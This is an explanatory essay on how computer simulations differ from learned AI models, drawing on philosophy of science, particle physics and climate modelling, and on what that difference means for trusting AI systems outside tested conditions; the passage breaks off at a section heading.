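# Computational simulations and AI systems: where the line lies and whether it matters for safety

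## What a simulation is and what a learned model is

A computer simulation is a program that imitates another system by running a model of it, usually step by step. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists wrote the first ones soon after the Second World War, and astronomers, engineers, epidemiologists and economists now depend on them. A learned model is a program whose behavior comes mainly from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules written by hand. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) runs on learned models, including the language models behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next piece of a text.

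Simulations and learned models often do the same job. Either can forecast tomorrow's weather, and a person who sees only the forecast usually cannot tell which produced it. Philosophers, scientists and people who work on AI safety disagree about how fundamental the difference is and whether it should affect how much people trust the output or how governments regulate the technology.

A cooling cup of coffee shows how a simulation works. The coffee starts at 90°C in a room at 20°C, so the gap between them is 70 degrees. Suppose this gap shrinks by 10% every minute. In the first minute the coffee cools by 7 degrees to 83°C. The gap is now 63 degrees, so in the second minute it cools by 6.3 degrees to 76.7°C. A program that applies the rule thirty times calculates, without anyone observing a real cup, that the coffee will be at about 23°C after half an hour. The cup is the target system, the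 thing in the world that the model is supposed to represent, and each application of the rule represents one minute of cooling.

### Definitions of computer simulation

Philosophers of science have never agreed on one definition of a simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised by Eric Winsberg and Ramón Alvarado in February 2026) gives several, and a program can count as a simulation under one but not another.

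The narrowest definition treats a simulation as an equation solver, a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behavior of a mathematical model. The behavior is approximate because many scientific models consist of continuous equations, and a computer has to divide time and space into steps, so strictly speaking it never solves the original equations. Real coffee cools continuously. If the 10% is a rate that applies at every instant, the exact answer after thirty minutes is 23.5°C, and the one-minute steps give a result half a degree too low. Under this definition, "a simulation" even means one particular implementation on one particular machine, since a different compiler can change the numbers.

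In 1990, the philosopher Paul Humphreys proposed an early version of the idea, which applied only to models that can't be solved exactly. The cup would not qualify, because a pocket calculator is enough to get the 23.5. This seems too narrow, since scientists also simulate plenty of systems that they could solve exactly. Durán (2019), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, traces the restriction to the 1960s, when Daniel Teichroew and John Lubin called simulation "a technique of last resort". Durán contrasts this with a second tradition, which begins with the economist Martin Shubik in 1960. For Shubik, simulating a system meant operating a model that represents it and using the model's behavior to draw conclusions about the real system. Much of the later argument about AI repeats this split between an emphasis on computation and an emphasis on resemblance.

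Winsberg's own broad definition covers the whole study, from choosing a model, turning it into code and running it to visualizing the results, interpreting them and justifying the conclusions. It is this broad because a simulation's results are not automatically reliable, and the reasons to trust them come partly from outside the equations. In a well-known example from fluid dynamics, modelers add "artificial viscosity", which treats a fluid as thicker than it really is, because the calculation would otherwise lose effects that they need. No theory of fluids dictates this, and people trust it because it has worked in the past. Even the cup example involves such choices, since somebody decided to ignore evaporation and the saucer.

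Humphreys later gave up the 1990 wording. Stephan Hartmann had objected that it left out time, and defined a simulation as one process that imitates another. R. I. G. Hughes then pointed out that some simulations imitate a structure, not a process. In 2004 Humphreys replaced his definition with the "core simulation," a concrete computing device that, through a process in time, produces solutions to a computational model that correctly represents its target's behavior, whether moving or static. If the model also gets the structure of the real system right, the device simulates that system with respect to that behavior. A program that gives the right temperatures for a cooling cup could therefore be a core simulation even if nothing inside it corresponds to how the cup loses heat.

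The word "correctly" seems to imply that a bad weather simulation is not a simulation at all. Alvarado's 2023 definition drops the word and treats a simulation as an instrument, closer to a telescope than to a theory. It defines a simulation as an arrangement of computing devices that produces intelligible solutions to an abstraction which people designed, or merely hypothesized, to mimic another system. The abstraction can be a physical theory, a list of behavioral rules or a rough causal sketch. A simulation that misrepresents its target is still a simulation, just as a broken telescope is still a telescope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this instrument view as an outlier in the field. The definition does not clearly exclude a neural network trained to mimic the atmosphere, whereas the narrow definition would at least raise the question of which equations the network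 was approximating.

The phrase "rules that people wrote down" covers several types of simulation. Equation-based simulations start from established theory. Some follow many separate bodies. For example, astronomers compute the gravitational pull among the pieces of a forming galaxy. Others follow a continuous medium, such as the air in a storm, which meteorologists divide into a grid so they can compute how the air in each cell changes.

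Agent-based simulations have no equation for the whole system. Each individual follows a local rule, and the modeler observes how the group behaves. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model, squares of two colors occupy a chessboard, and each prefers to have some neighbors of its own color. Schelling found that even mild preferences produced fully segregated boards after several rounds. His rule is a guess about people and is far less established than a law of physics, but people readily call the program a simulation. Durán lists cellular automata, such as John Conway's famous Game of Life, as a separate category. They are grids in which every cell follows the same rule about its immediate neighbors.

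Monte Carlo simulations use randomness as a method of calculation. To estimate pi, a program scatters points at random over a square with a circle inscribed in it. The share that lands in the circle is close to pi divided by four. Till Grüne-Yanoff and Paul Weirich denied that this imitates anything, because the random points are a way to compute a number and don't represent a target system. One reply is that the program simulates an imaginary process of dropping objects onto a square. That seems fair, though it makes the word "simulation" less informative. When the target is itself random, a Monte Carlo program simulates it in the ordinary sense.

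### Learned models

Suppose we have the same cup but not the rule, only four thermometer readings taken at zero, one, two and three minutes. Someone who knows nothing about heat could still draw a straight line through the readings and use it to predict the temperature at other times. That line is a learned model, about as small as one can be.

A line has two adjustable numbers, its starting height and its slope. These are the model's parameters, and training is the procedure that sets them from examples. Training usually minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the line and the readings. For these four readings, the best line starts at 89.7°C and falls by 6.32 degrees a minute. It comes within about a third of a degree of every reading.

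| Minutes | Cooling rule (°C) | Fitted line (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| 1 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 71.0 | 70.7 |
| 10 | 44.4 | 26.5 |
| 30 | 23.0 | −100.0 |

The two columns are close for the first three minutes. The line reaches room temperature after eleven minutes and drops below the freezing point of water after a little over fourteen. At thirty minutes, it predicts that the coffee will be at about minus 100°C.

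Using a model in conditions unlike those that supplied its data is called extrapolation, and the usual test of a learned model can completely miss the errors it causes. In that test, the developer sets some examples aside, trains the model on the rest, and then checks its predictions against the held-out examples. This guards against a model that has merely memorized its data. Suppose the held-out example is a reading taken at ninety seconds. The line predicts 80.2°C, the thermometer shows 79.8°C, and the model passes. It would do about as well on a thousand held-out readings from the first three minutes, which would be good evidence of its accuracy over that period but almost no evidence of its accuracy in the thirtieth minute.

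A more flexible formula than a straight line does not help with these data. The cubic curve that runs exactly through all four readings also predicts about minus 100°C at thirty minutes, though it is a coincidence that it lands so near the line. With more varied data, taken over the whole half hour and from many cups and rooms, someone could fit a flexible curve that gives excellent predictions without knowing any law of cooling.

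A neural network, the most common sort of learned model, passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and a large one has billions of parameters. No formula gives their best values directly, so the training program starts from random ones. It compares the network's outputs with the examples, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the right answer is whatever piece of text came next. Further rounds of training, known as post-training, then turn the text predictor into an assistant. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, gains in capability increasingly come from post-training.

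No one writes down a rule for the task itself at any point in the process. People do specify the layout of the network, the measure of error and the data, all of which affect what the network learns. But a developer who wants to know what a trained network will do with an unfamiliar input cannot look up the relevant rule, because there may not be one that a person could read.

### Where the 10% came from

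The coffee simulation reached 23°C because its rule had the right form, a loss in proportion to the remaining gap, which comes from physics. But the 10% rate depends on the cup. A thick mug with a lid might lose 4% a minute and a tin cup 15%, and the only practical way to find the rate is to measure it. Two readings are enough. The gap went from 70 degrees to 63, and 63 divided by 70 is 0.9, which gives a loss of 10%. So the simulation contains a parameter fitted to data, just as the line does. The difference is that a person fixed the form of the simulation's rule beforehand and left one number open.

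Serious simulations have the same character. Durán examines a program by the physicists M. M. Woolfson and G. J. Pert that simulates a moon being stretched and squeezed by its planet's gravity. The program applies Newton's physics to a moon made of three point masses joined by springs. The springs lose energy as they flex, so the orbit gradually becomes rounder. The equations describe no particular moon until someone fills in the values: a planet of 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, near the mass of Jupiter; a satellite of 3 × 10²² kilograms, which Durán likens to Neptune's moon Triton; a starting distance of 100,000 kilometers; and an initial time step of ten seconds. With other numbers, the same code simulates another pair of bodies. Climate models also contain parameters that scientists tune to observations, and much of the dispute over learned models is about how much that fact matters.

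A written rule can also produce nonsense. Durán points out that a user could set the gravitational constant to 2, in the usual units, and the program would still compute orbits, but for a universe that does not exist. Similarly, if someone opens a window ten minutes after the cup starts cooling, the 10% no longer holds and the prediction of 23°C is wrong. The rule predicts accurately further ahead than the line because the process it describes usually stays the same from the third minute to the thirtieth, but when the process changes, the rule is extrapolating too.

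### Verification, validation and opacity

Engineers check simulations through verification and validation, and both terms also apply to learned models. Verification means checking that a program correctly solves the equations or does the task it is meant to. Validation means checking a model's outputs against the real world for a stated use.

A standard way to verify a simulation is to shorten the time steps and check whether the answer settles. One-minute steps put the coffee at 23.0°C after half an hour, half-minute steps at 23.2°C and six-second steps at 23.4°C, approaching the exact answer of 23.5°C. This check can be done without any coffee, but validation requires someone to measure the temperature of a real cup at thirty minutes. Whether the result is good enough then depends on the stated use. An error of half a degree doesn't matter to someone who wants to drink the coffee, but it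 matters a good deal to a chemist measuring heat. The fitted line passes verification because it is the best straight line through the four readings, but it is valid only for the first few minutes and is useless for predicting the temperature at thirty minutes.

Scientists often have little data to check a simulation against, because they tend to simulate what they cannot easily observe, such as next century's climate or the inside of a star. They may then validate parts of the simulation separately, or rely on their understanding of why it gives the results it does. Opacity limits the second approach. It is the degree to which people cannot know or understand why a computation gave its result. Humphreys made it relative to a person and a time, so a process is opaque to someone who does not, at that moment, know everything about it that bears on the result. Anyone can follow a calculation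 made up of thirty subtractions, but a large climate simulation is opaque to every individual who works on it, even though somebody once understood each line of its code. A developer can print out every parameter of a trained network and still learn little about why it gives its results.

### How the two words parted

People did not always keep "simulation" and "artificial intelligence" apart. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave AI its name, proposed a two-month, ten-person study of the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it."

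Simulating intelligence here seems to mean having a machine do what intelligent people do. But the word has other uses in the same few pages. McCarthy and colleagues remark that if a machine can do a job, an automatic calculator can be programmed to simulate the machine, where "simulate" means little more than taking over the machine's work. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four proposers, had worked on simulating nerve nets to test theories in neurophysiology. This is the scientist's sense of the word, in which a simulation represents a target system and is used to test a theory about it. In the conjecture, a precise description of learning or reasoning also comes before the machine that simulates it. Learned models are largely built without that description. Networks can recognize faces and continue conversations, though nobody has a precise description of how to do either.

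*Computers and Thought* (Feigenbaum and Feldman, 1963), a well-known early collection of papers in the field, placed one group of papers under "Artificial Intelligence" and another under "Simulation of Cognitive Processes". The artificial intelligence group included Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved with practice. The simulation group included the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who compared the program's steps with records of people thinking aloud as they worked on the same puzzles. A checkers program succeeds if it wins, whatever method it uses, but a simulation of human thought has to work through a problem as people do. It would therefore be a worse simulation if it never made human mistakes.

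The separation held fairly well for decades, until researchers began to describe language models as simulators and the old ambiguity returned. Someone who calls a chatbot "just a simulation" may be referring to how people made the model, what it represents, or what it does in the world. These are separate questions, and the coffee programs compare differently on each. People made the two programs in plainly different ways, though the difference is smaller than it first appears, since both contain a number taken from a thermometer. The rule has a part that represents the temperature gap driving the cooling, whereas the line's slope matches the cup only for a few minutes. What the programs do in the world depends on what people connect them to. If each controlled a hotplate that came on when the predicted temperature fell below 40°C, both would heat the plate, the line at the eighth minute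 and the rule at the twelfth.

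## The view that simulations and learned models differ in kind

The case for a difference in kind rests mainly on what people put into each program. Someone who simulates a cooling cup has to start with a belief about heat, but someone who fits a line through four thermometer readings does not need one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Winsberg and Alvarado call computer simulations and AI methods "quite distinct". They argue that scientists mostly use simulations where they have carefully gathered data and can assume some established theory and some causal connections. Scientists tend to use machine learning, which fits learned models to data, where they do not know the causes or where there may be none to find.

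Winsberg and Alvarado also grant that, at a high enough level of abstraction, both methods aim to predict the possible states of a system. Researchers in fields such as astrophysics often combine them. But even when two programs make the same prediction, people may have quite different reasons to believe each one, and defenders of the view look for the difference in kind in those reasons.

### Downward, motley and autonomous

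In 1999, Winsberg described the knowledge that scientists get from simulations as downward, motley and autonomous. It is downward because it works down from accepted theory to a particular case. A person who trusts Newton's laws already has some reason to trust an orbit computed from them, before comparing it with observations. The knowledge is motley because theory is never enough on its own, so the result also depends on approximations, tuned parameters, coding tricks, deliberate fictions and the hardware. It is autonomous because scientists usually have too few observations to justify it by comparison alone.

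Learned models are at least as motley. Developers choose how many layers a network has, how far each training step moves the parameters, and whether to use techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to make it less likely to memorize its examples. Few of these choices follow from theory, and developers mostly keep what has worked.

Learned models usually lack the downward part. Nobody derives a face-recognition network from an accepted theory of faces, so almost all the justification for its answers has to come from comparing them with data. This makes autonomy a much bigger problem, because a learned model used where there are no observations is like a simulation of the inside of a star, but without the theory that gives people reason to trust the simulation.

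Wendy Parker objected that Winsberg's features fit physics and other sciences with strong theories much better than they fit the social sciences. Schelling's segregation model, for example, isn't derived from an established theory. Winsberg and Alvarado now agree with her. Some simulations therefore lack an established theory, as learned models do, and the view works best as a claim about simulations that rest on well-tested theory. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss objected that ordinary pencil-and-paper models already have all three features, and Winsberg replied that the combination is new. Their dispute is about whether simulation raises new problems for philosophy, and it hardly affects the comparison with learned models.

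### Opacity in particle physics

Another argument for a difference in kind starts from opacity. *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, by Boge and Grünke, compares the two methods in particle physics, which relies heavily on both. Its main example is ATLAS, a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where physicists smash protons together and study the debris. The physicists also simulate these collisions in stages: two constituents of the protons collide, a shower of particles follows, these combine into composite particles, and some of those decay before they reach the detector. Another program then computes how the surviving particles interact with the detector's material. The full simulation can involve about a million lines of code in several programming languages, which is more than any one person could review. Some of the code follows from fundamental theory,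 and some consists of formulas fitted to measurements.

Boge and Grünke call this opacity induced by complexity, and they argue that the ATLAS physicists have largely overcome it. People wrote each piece of the code for a purpose, usually based on a model of the physics, so the team can test the pieces separately and then together. They also understand many of the ways the pieces interfere with each other. For example, two stages of the simulation can produce the same final particles, which would count some collisions twice. The physicists knew this in advance and added a rule that rejects the duplicates.

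Neural networks are complex too. One that Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson tested on particle data in 2014 had five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) with 300 units each, which allows more than two trillion paths through them. Boge and Grünke think the way networks are trained adds a second problem, which they call opacity induced by the method. Scientists repeatedly adjust a simulation themselves to improve it, but nobody guides the individual steps of a network's training or can tell from the final parameters how the training program arrived at them. The contrast may be slightly too sharp, since developers can save copies of a network as training proceeds. But each copy is another long list of numbers, none of which a person chose for a reason.

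The demon in Boge and Grünke's title is an imaginary intellect, described by Pierre-Simon Laplace, with far more power to calculate than any human. It could work through every step of the ATLAS code and of a network's training, so both kinds of opacity come from human limits. Boge and Grünke suspect that learned models also have a deeper kind, which they call model-opacity and which might remain even for the demon. Someone could know exactly how a network turns inputs into outputs and still not know what in the world makes the outputs right.

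The 2014 experiment shows why physicists care. The networks had to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson from collisions that ended in the same particles without one. Physicists normally help such programs by calculating informative combinations of the measurements, such as the mass of a particle that must have decayed during the collision. After training on 2.6 million collisions, the deep network did better with nearly raw measurements alone than simpler methods did with both the measurements and the physicists' combinations. It had apparently found useful combinations of its own, but nobody could identify them simply by inspecting the network.

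A network is therefore a black box in two ways, in how it learns and in what it learns about the world. Two studies that Boge and Grünke discuss show that researchers can make progress on one without making progress on the other. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tracked how much information each layer of a network carried during training. The layers first gained information about the right answer. Then, in a much longer phase, they lost information about the input that wasn't needed for the answer. The inputs were patterns of twelve points on a sphere, which could have represented almost anything, so the result concerns only how the network learns.

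Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek tested which information a network relied on to detect a hypothetical new particle, regardless of what happened during its training. They removed one physical quantity at a time from the data to see how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, removing the information about its mass reduced the network to guessing. For another, the network still beat chance until they also removed information about the angles at which the decay products flew off. However, they knew which quantities to try because they had simulated the particle themselves. If a network flagged something entirely unexpected in real data, nobody would know in advance which quantities to remove.

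A theory-based simulation does not really have this second dimension, because its authors had to write down the physics before they could run it. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, concludes that opacity does not in principle prevent us from gaining knowledge from simulations, but that model-opacity could be a fundamental obstacle for machine learning.

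This is probably the best version of the opacity argument, but it does not establish that simulations and learned models differ in kind. Boge and Grünke themselves point out that model-opacity is older than computers. In 1885, Johann Balmer found a formula for the pattern of lines in the light from hydrogen, and nobody could explain why it worked until the early quantum theory. Simulations can also be less clear than the argument assumes. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, discusses climate models in which programmers have added many patches that make the code work but have no theoretical basis. With enough patches, even skilled people may not know which overall procedure the program carries out. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, defines opacity as the degree to which humans find it difficult to know and understand why a method gives its outcomes. Beisbart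 writes about simulations, but a definition like this would put simulations and learned models on a single scale.

### Link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity.

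Sullivan's first example is Schelling's simulation, in which mild preferences about neighbors produce a segregated board. People learn the same thing about segregation from it whether they run it on a computer or with coins on a checkerboard. In 1971 it showed how segregation could arise, but it could not explain why any real city was segregated, because nobody had shown that such preferences drove real people's moves. Studies in the early 1990s found limited evidence that they did. With that evidence the simulation could explain more, even though the program itself was no clearer than before.

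Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained the first, called deep patient, on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. It predicted which of 78 conditions patients would develop, with accuracy 15% higher than before, but it did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine checkups, so a record of the test is weak evidence of illness. If so, the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, and its link to the diseases is uncertain.

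The second network classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Here the link is strong because dermatologists have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with melanoma. Doctors can learn from the network without knowing how it works internally. However, it is unreliable on darker skin because its developers used mainly images of white skin.

The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it correctly identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83%. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones, and much of the other evidence goes against the theory. The link is so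 weak that people can learn almost nothing about the causes of sexual orientation from the network's accuracy.

Sullivan allows that people would gain very little understanding from a complete black box, where they knew only the inputs and outputs. But developers know much more than that about their networks, including how they trained them and roughly which features matter.

This reply removes one reason for separating all simulations from all learned models, since Schelling's simulation began with a weak link to the world and the melanoma network has a strong one. It does less to weaken the argument from theory, because someone who builds a simulation on well-tested physics starts with evidence that links it to the world, while someone who trains a network usually has to gather that evidence afterward. Sullivan is also writing about understanding, and people who want a forecast may be content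 with an accurate one they don't understand.

### Clouds in a warmer climate

Kawamleh (2021), in *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, argues that learned models can fall short at prediction as well. Clouds form through convection, the rising of warm air, and much of this happens on scales far smaller than the grid cells of a global climate model. Modelers therefore use a parameterization, a simplified formula that estimates the clouds' effect from conditions in the whole cell. One common assumption in these formulas was that cumulus clouds form only where the air is unstable in a particular way. A 1979 study of the tropical Atlantic found less convection where there was more instability, which lowered scientists' confidence in the models that used the assumption. They could run this check because the formulas included an assumption about how clouds work.

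Cloud-resolving models compute large clouds directly on a much finer grid, but they need too much computing power for long global predictions. In 2018, Stephan Rasp, Michael Pritchard and Pierre Gentine trained a nine-layer neural network to get the same benefit with less computing power. They trained it on about a year of output from a cloud-resolving model, some 140 million examples, and put it into a global climate model in place of the usual formula. The resulting hybrid model, a simulation with a learned part, reproduced the average climate and the main patterns of variability in runs of up to 50 years, and it effectively conserved energy.

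Rasp and colleagues then raised the temperature of the sea surface. The model ran stably with up to 3 degrees of warming. At 4 degrees the tropical rain belt faded, unrealistic patterns appeared in the lower atmosphere, and temperature errors became large, especially in the stratosphere. They concluded that the network could not handle temperatures above those in its training data. Kawamleh lists three more studies, published between 2018 and 2020, in which learned models also failed to generalize.

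Kawamleh's explanation is that the network doesn't represent any processes, even indirectly. It reproduced the relations between numbers in one data set, and those relations changed when the climate did. This also makes the network harder to check, because scientists can examine a traditional formula's assumptions but can only test how well the network's output fits the data. Kawamleh thinks a good fit is weak evidence that the network captured anything about convection. Modelers had already tuned parts of the cloud-resolving model to match observations, and Rasp and colleagues then trained the network to match that model, so the network would probably have fit well either way.

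The view predicts the failure at 4 degrees, so the failure is evidence for it. Kawamleh's diagnosis is harder to establish. The training data came from a single climate, so the model may have failed because the data were too narrow, not because it doesn't represent the processes involved. If so, wider data could fix the problem. The traditional formulas are also not a high standard for comparison. Kawamleh accepts that scientists tune them to past observations and that they cause the largest uncertainty in climate predictions.

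Climate scientists remain divided. Janni Yuval, who co-wrote one of the four studies on Kawamleh's list, argues in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that learning from high-resolution data that closely resemble the real physics will be much more accurate than a simplified theory. The University of Reading's press release *Climate science AI builds genuine understanding of climate system* (2021) describes a study that concluded that widely used learning programs capture how the climate works and that people can therefore trust them. *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines*, Slashdot's summary of a February 2026 Quanta Magazine article, reports that clouds still account for more than half of the variation between climate predictions. Tapio Schneider's group at Caltech keeps the traditional physics equations and uses machine learning to set the cloud parameters in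 them. Chris Bretherton's group at the Allen Institute for AI disagrees sharply with this method.

### What the view implies for trust

Suppose someone carries the cup of coffee outdoors, where it is 0°C and nobody has taken a reading. The cooling rule uses the temperature of the surroundings. The gap between the coffee and the air is now 90 degrees, so the rule gives 65.6°C after three minutes. The fitted line doesn't use the temperature of the surroundings, so it still gives 70.7°C, which was nearly right indoors.

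The first number is believable because people have tested the physics of cooling on many objects at many temperatures. This evidence bears on the cup outdoors even though nobody has tried the program there. In this sense, theory can justify predictions in untried conditions. The line's forecast for the thirtieth minute showed that a record of fit is not enough to justify such predictions, and that people need some other reason to think the pattern will continue beyond the conditions in which they checked the model.

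The license has limits, however, because theory gives much less support to the motley part of a simulation than to the downward part. The rule's 10%, for example, came from indoor readings, and a wind would probably raise it. Kawamleh similarly argues that tuning climate models heavily to the past weakens their predictions about a different future. On this view, people should trust a simulation outside tested conditions only as far as the parts that matter there come from theory. In a hybrid model, the learned part may limit how far it can be trusted, as it did at 4 degrees of warming.

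This matters for AI safety because, even if an AI system behaves well on thousands of test tasks, its developers have no established theory of trained networks that would extend those results to a new kind of task. Mechanics, by contrast, lets an engineer calculate the load on a bridge that nobody has built yet. Some philosophers, known as computational reliabilists, put more weight on a good track record, but even they need a reason to think that it applies to the case at hand.

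The most direct evidence against the view would be learned models that repeatedly make accurate predictions well outside their training data, especially where theory-based simulations of the same system do worse. It would also weaken the view if simulations failed about as often as learned models once conditions change, since the theory in them would then be giving little protection. And if researchers regularly found the relevant physical laws inside trained networks, the claim that learned models lack theory would be false of those networks, even though nobody had put the theory there. Prediction outside the training data is easier to test on weather than on the climate of 2100, because researchers can leave the strongest storms out of a network's training data and see whether it predicts them, while nobody can check predictions for 2100 yet.

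## The view that they differ only in degree

The opposing view starts from the fact that the 10% in the cooling rule came from thermometer readings. If simulations contain numbers fitted to data, and learned models consist almost entirely of such numbers, the two may belong on a single scale. Hasse and Lenhard argue for something close to this in *Boon and Bane*. They see a "continuous transition" between physical models and correlations, which are formulas that only summarize data, and they treat neural networks as an extreme case of correlations. They took their examples from thermodynamics because its theory is so strong. If adjustable numbers matter there, they should matter at least as much in fields with weaker theory.

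### Fitting a gas equation

The simplest equation for a gas is pv = RT, where p is the pressure, v the volume per mole, T the temperature and R a constant that is the same for every substance. It works for any gas that is thin enough. In a denser gas the molecules attract each other and take up room, and both effects differ from one substance to another. In 1873, Johannes van der Waals allowed for this with two extra numbers:

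p = RT/(v − b) − a/v²

Here b stands for the volume the molecules take up and a for the attraction between them. For a mole of carbon dioxide in a one-liter container at 300 kelvin, the simple equation gives a pressure of 24.9 bar. With textbook values of a and b, van der Waals's equation gives 22.4 bar, which is much closer to the real pressure.

The form of this equation comes from theory, but nobody can calculate a and b for a real fluid from more basic physics. Modelers instead start with a guess, compute the pressures, compare them with laboratory measurements, change a and b to shrink the difference, and repeat. In outline, a training program fits a neural network the same way, though a network has far more numbers to adjust and no physical equation to constrain them.

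The loop can also make a parameter lose its physical meaning. The value of b depends heavily on which measurements the modeler chose to fit, so Hasse and Lenhard warn against reading it as a measurement of the molecules. Some models of liquids place the molecules at fixed sites, as in a crystal, and then fit the "interaction energies" between neighbors. Real liquids have no fixed sites, so the fitted energies have nothing to do with the energies they are named after. Some formulas for mixtures even give a different answer when a modeler treats a pure fluid as a mixture of two identical halves, though the answer should stay the same. Once fitted, these formulas can still work well in practice.

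Computers have made this kind of fitting easy. Van der Waals's equation now has more than 400 variants, and a modern equation of the same general type may have 30 or more adjustable parameters. Hasse and Lenhard propose that a physical model should never need more adjustable parameters than a purely statistical formula that describes the data equally well. If it does, the theory in it probably adds nothing to the fit.

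Theory is still necessary. Hasse and Lenhard think that a fitted model is often useful only near the conditions its data came from, and that how far beyond them it remains useful depends largely on the quality of the theory behind it. Winsberg and Kawamleh could accept that. The disagreement is about whether one can tell from the label "simulation" how much good theory a program contains.

### A climate model that warmed too much

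Climate modelers tune their parameterizations in a similar loop, usually by hand and toward the end of a model's development. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, nearly all the modeling groups in one survey tuned the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, mostly by adjusting uncertain cloud parameters. Without some tuning, a model's climate would drift away from the real one.

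Modelers rarely publish the details, but Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) describe one case frankly in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*. In October 2013, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg finished a new version of its atmosphere model that corrected several programming errors. The team soon found that the model's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, had risen from 3.5 to about 7 degrees. Low clouds over the tropical oceans were disappearing too readily as the simulated climate warmed, and since these clouds reflect sunlight, their loss caused further warming. The old version had already simulated more warming over the twentieth century than actually occurred, so the new one was bound to overestimate it even more.

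The team decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 degrees. Mauritsen and Roeckner say this target reflected the group's collective experience in 2014 rather than any elaborate calculation.

A full measurement of climate sensitivity takes weeks or months of computing, so the team used a shortcut. They ran the atmosphere alone for ten simulated years with normal sea temperatures and for another ten with the sea 4 degrees warmer. They compared how much more energy the planet lost to space for each degree of warming. A planet that loses half as much per degree has to warm twice as far to get back into balance. The planet in the new version lost about half as much as in the old one, which gave the estimate of 7 degrees. Both runs finished overnight, so the team could change a parameter and see the effect the next morning.

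The most effective parameter controlled how strongly air rising in small clouds mixes with the air around it. Increasing it tenfold in an early test removed most of the extra sensitivity. Later changes raised the sensitivity back to nearly 5 degrees, and some other remedies had side effects. For example, keeping more ice in cold clouds lowered the sensitivity, but icy clouds reflect less sunlight, and the model then had trouble keeping enough Arctic sea ice. After more adjustments, the team settled on a version with a sensitivity of 2.8 degrees that reproduced the past century's warming very well.

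That match is weak evidence that the model is right, as Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge, because the team tuned the model to produce it. The team also put no limits on the individual cloud effects, so the total could be about right even if the parts are wrong. In a survey of 23 modeling centers, 35% called twentieth-century warming an important tuning target and 30% did not consider it at all.

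Observations don't fully determine the parameters either. In *Tuning the climate of a global model*, Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues tuned an earlier version of the Hamburg model in three different ways and got three plausible climates. Some modelers now use machine learning for part of the tuning. *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model with machine-learning-based emulators and history matching* describes a learned model that imitates a conventional climate model with less computation, so that the climate model's developers can rule out parameter values that conflict with observations.

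The Hamburg case also gives some support to the opposing view, because the team could explain why the mixing parameter worked, whereas nobody could give such an explanation for a parameter in a large neural network. The team's explanation was that stronger mixing leaves more moisture between about one and three kilometers up, so clouds form there as well, and in a warmer climate the gains at that height partly make up for the losses below.

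### How theory gets into learned models

Learned models might contain theory, just as simulations can contain fitted numbers. Some philosophers have described machine learning as free of theory, while others have replied that it needs expert knowledge at every stage. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue that both positions are too simple.

The argument begins with a standard simulation of an epidemic, which divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or removed (by recovery or death). Nobody could write this model without some theory of disease. Its equations move people from susceptible to infected and from infected to removed, but never back to susceptible, because the modelers assume, based on immunology, that people who recover are immune. Modelers use data only to set the rates of infection and removal.

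By contrast, an engineer can build a neural network while knowing very little about its subject. The same training procedure works for predicting cancer risk from age or income from financial risk. Termine and colleagues call such work "theory-indifferent." A network can predict accurately without theory, though engineers sometimes use it. For example, the developers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, arranged its network to follow the stages in which a protein's structure builds up.

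Theory gets into a network mainly through its training data. Biologists organize their databases under categories that come from biological theory, so a network trained on one absorbs some of that theory even though the training procedure doesn't use it. Termine and colleagues call this "theory-infection."

Scientists draw on theory again when they want to use the finished model. In 2011, Emidio Capriotti and Russ Altman built a program that used 51 values for each mutation to classify it as cancer-causing or neutral. They compared its results with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of biological processes. Terms such as "growth" scored high for the cancer-causing mutations, which fits what experiments have shown. In Termine and colleagues' view, the comparison did not make the program more reliable, but it showed biologists what the program had detected and how they might use it.

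This only partly supports a difference in degree. Termine and colleagues think the way learned models are built is becoming more theory-indifferent. In psychiatric brain imaging, for example, researchers used to select features such as cortical thickness because theory linked them to a disorder, but newer networks extract their own features directly from the scans. Theory in the data also gives less reason to trust a prediction than theory in the rule. The assumption about immunity gives people a reason to apply the epidemic model to a new outbreak, whereas well-organized categories in a database are no reason to expect a network to work on cases unlike those in the database.

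### Computational reliabilism

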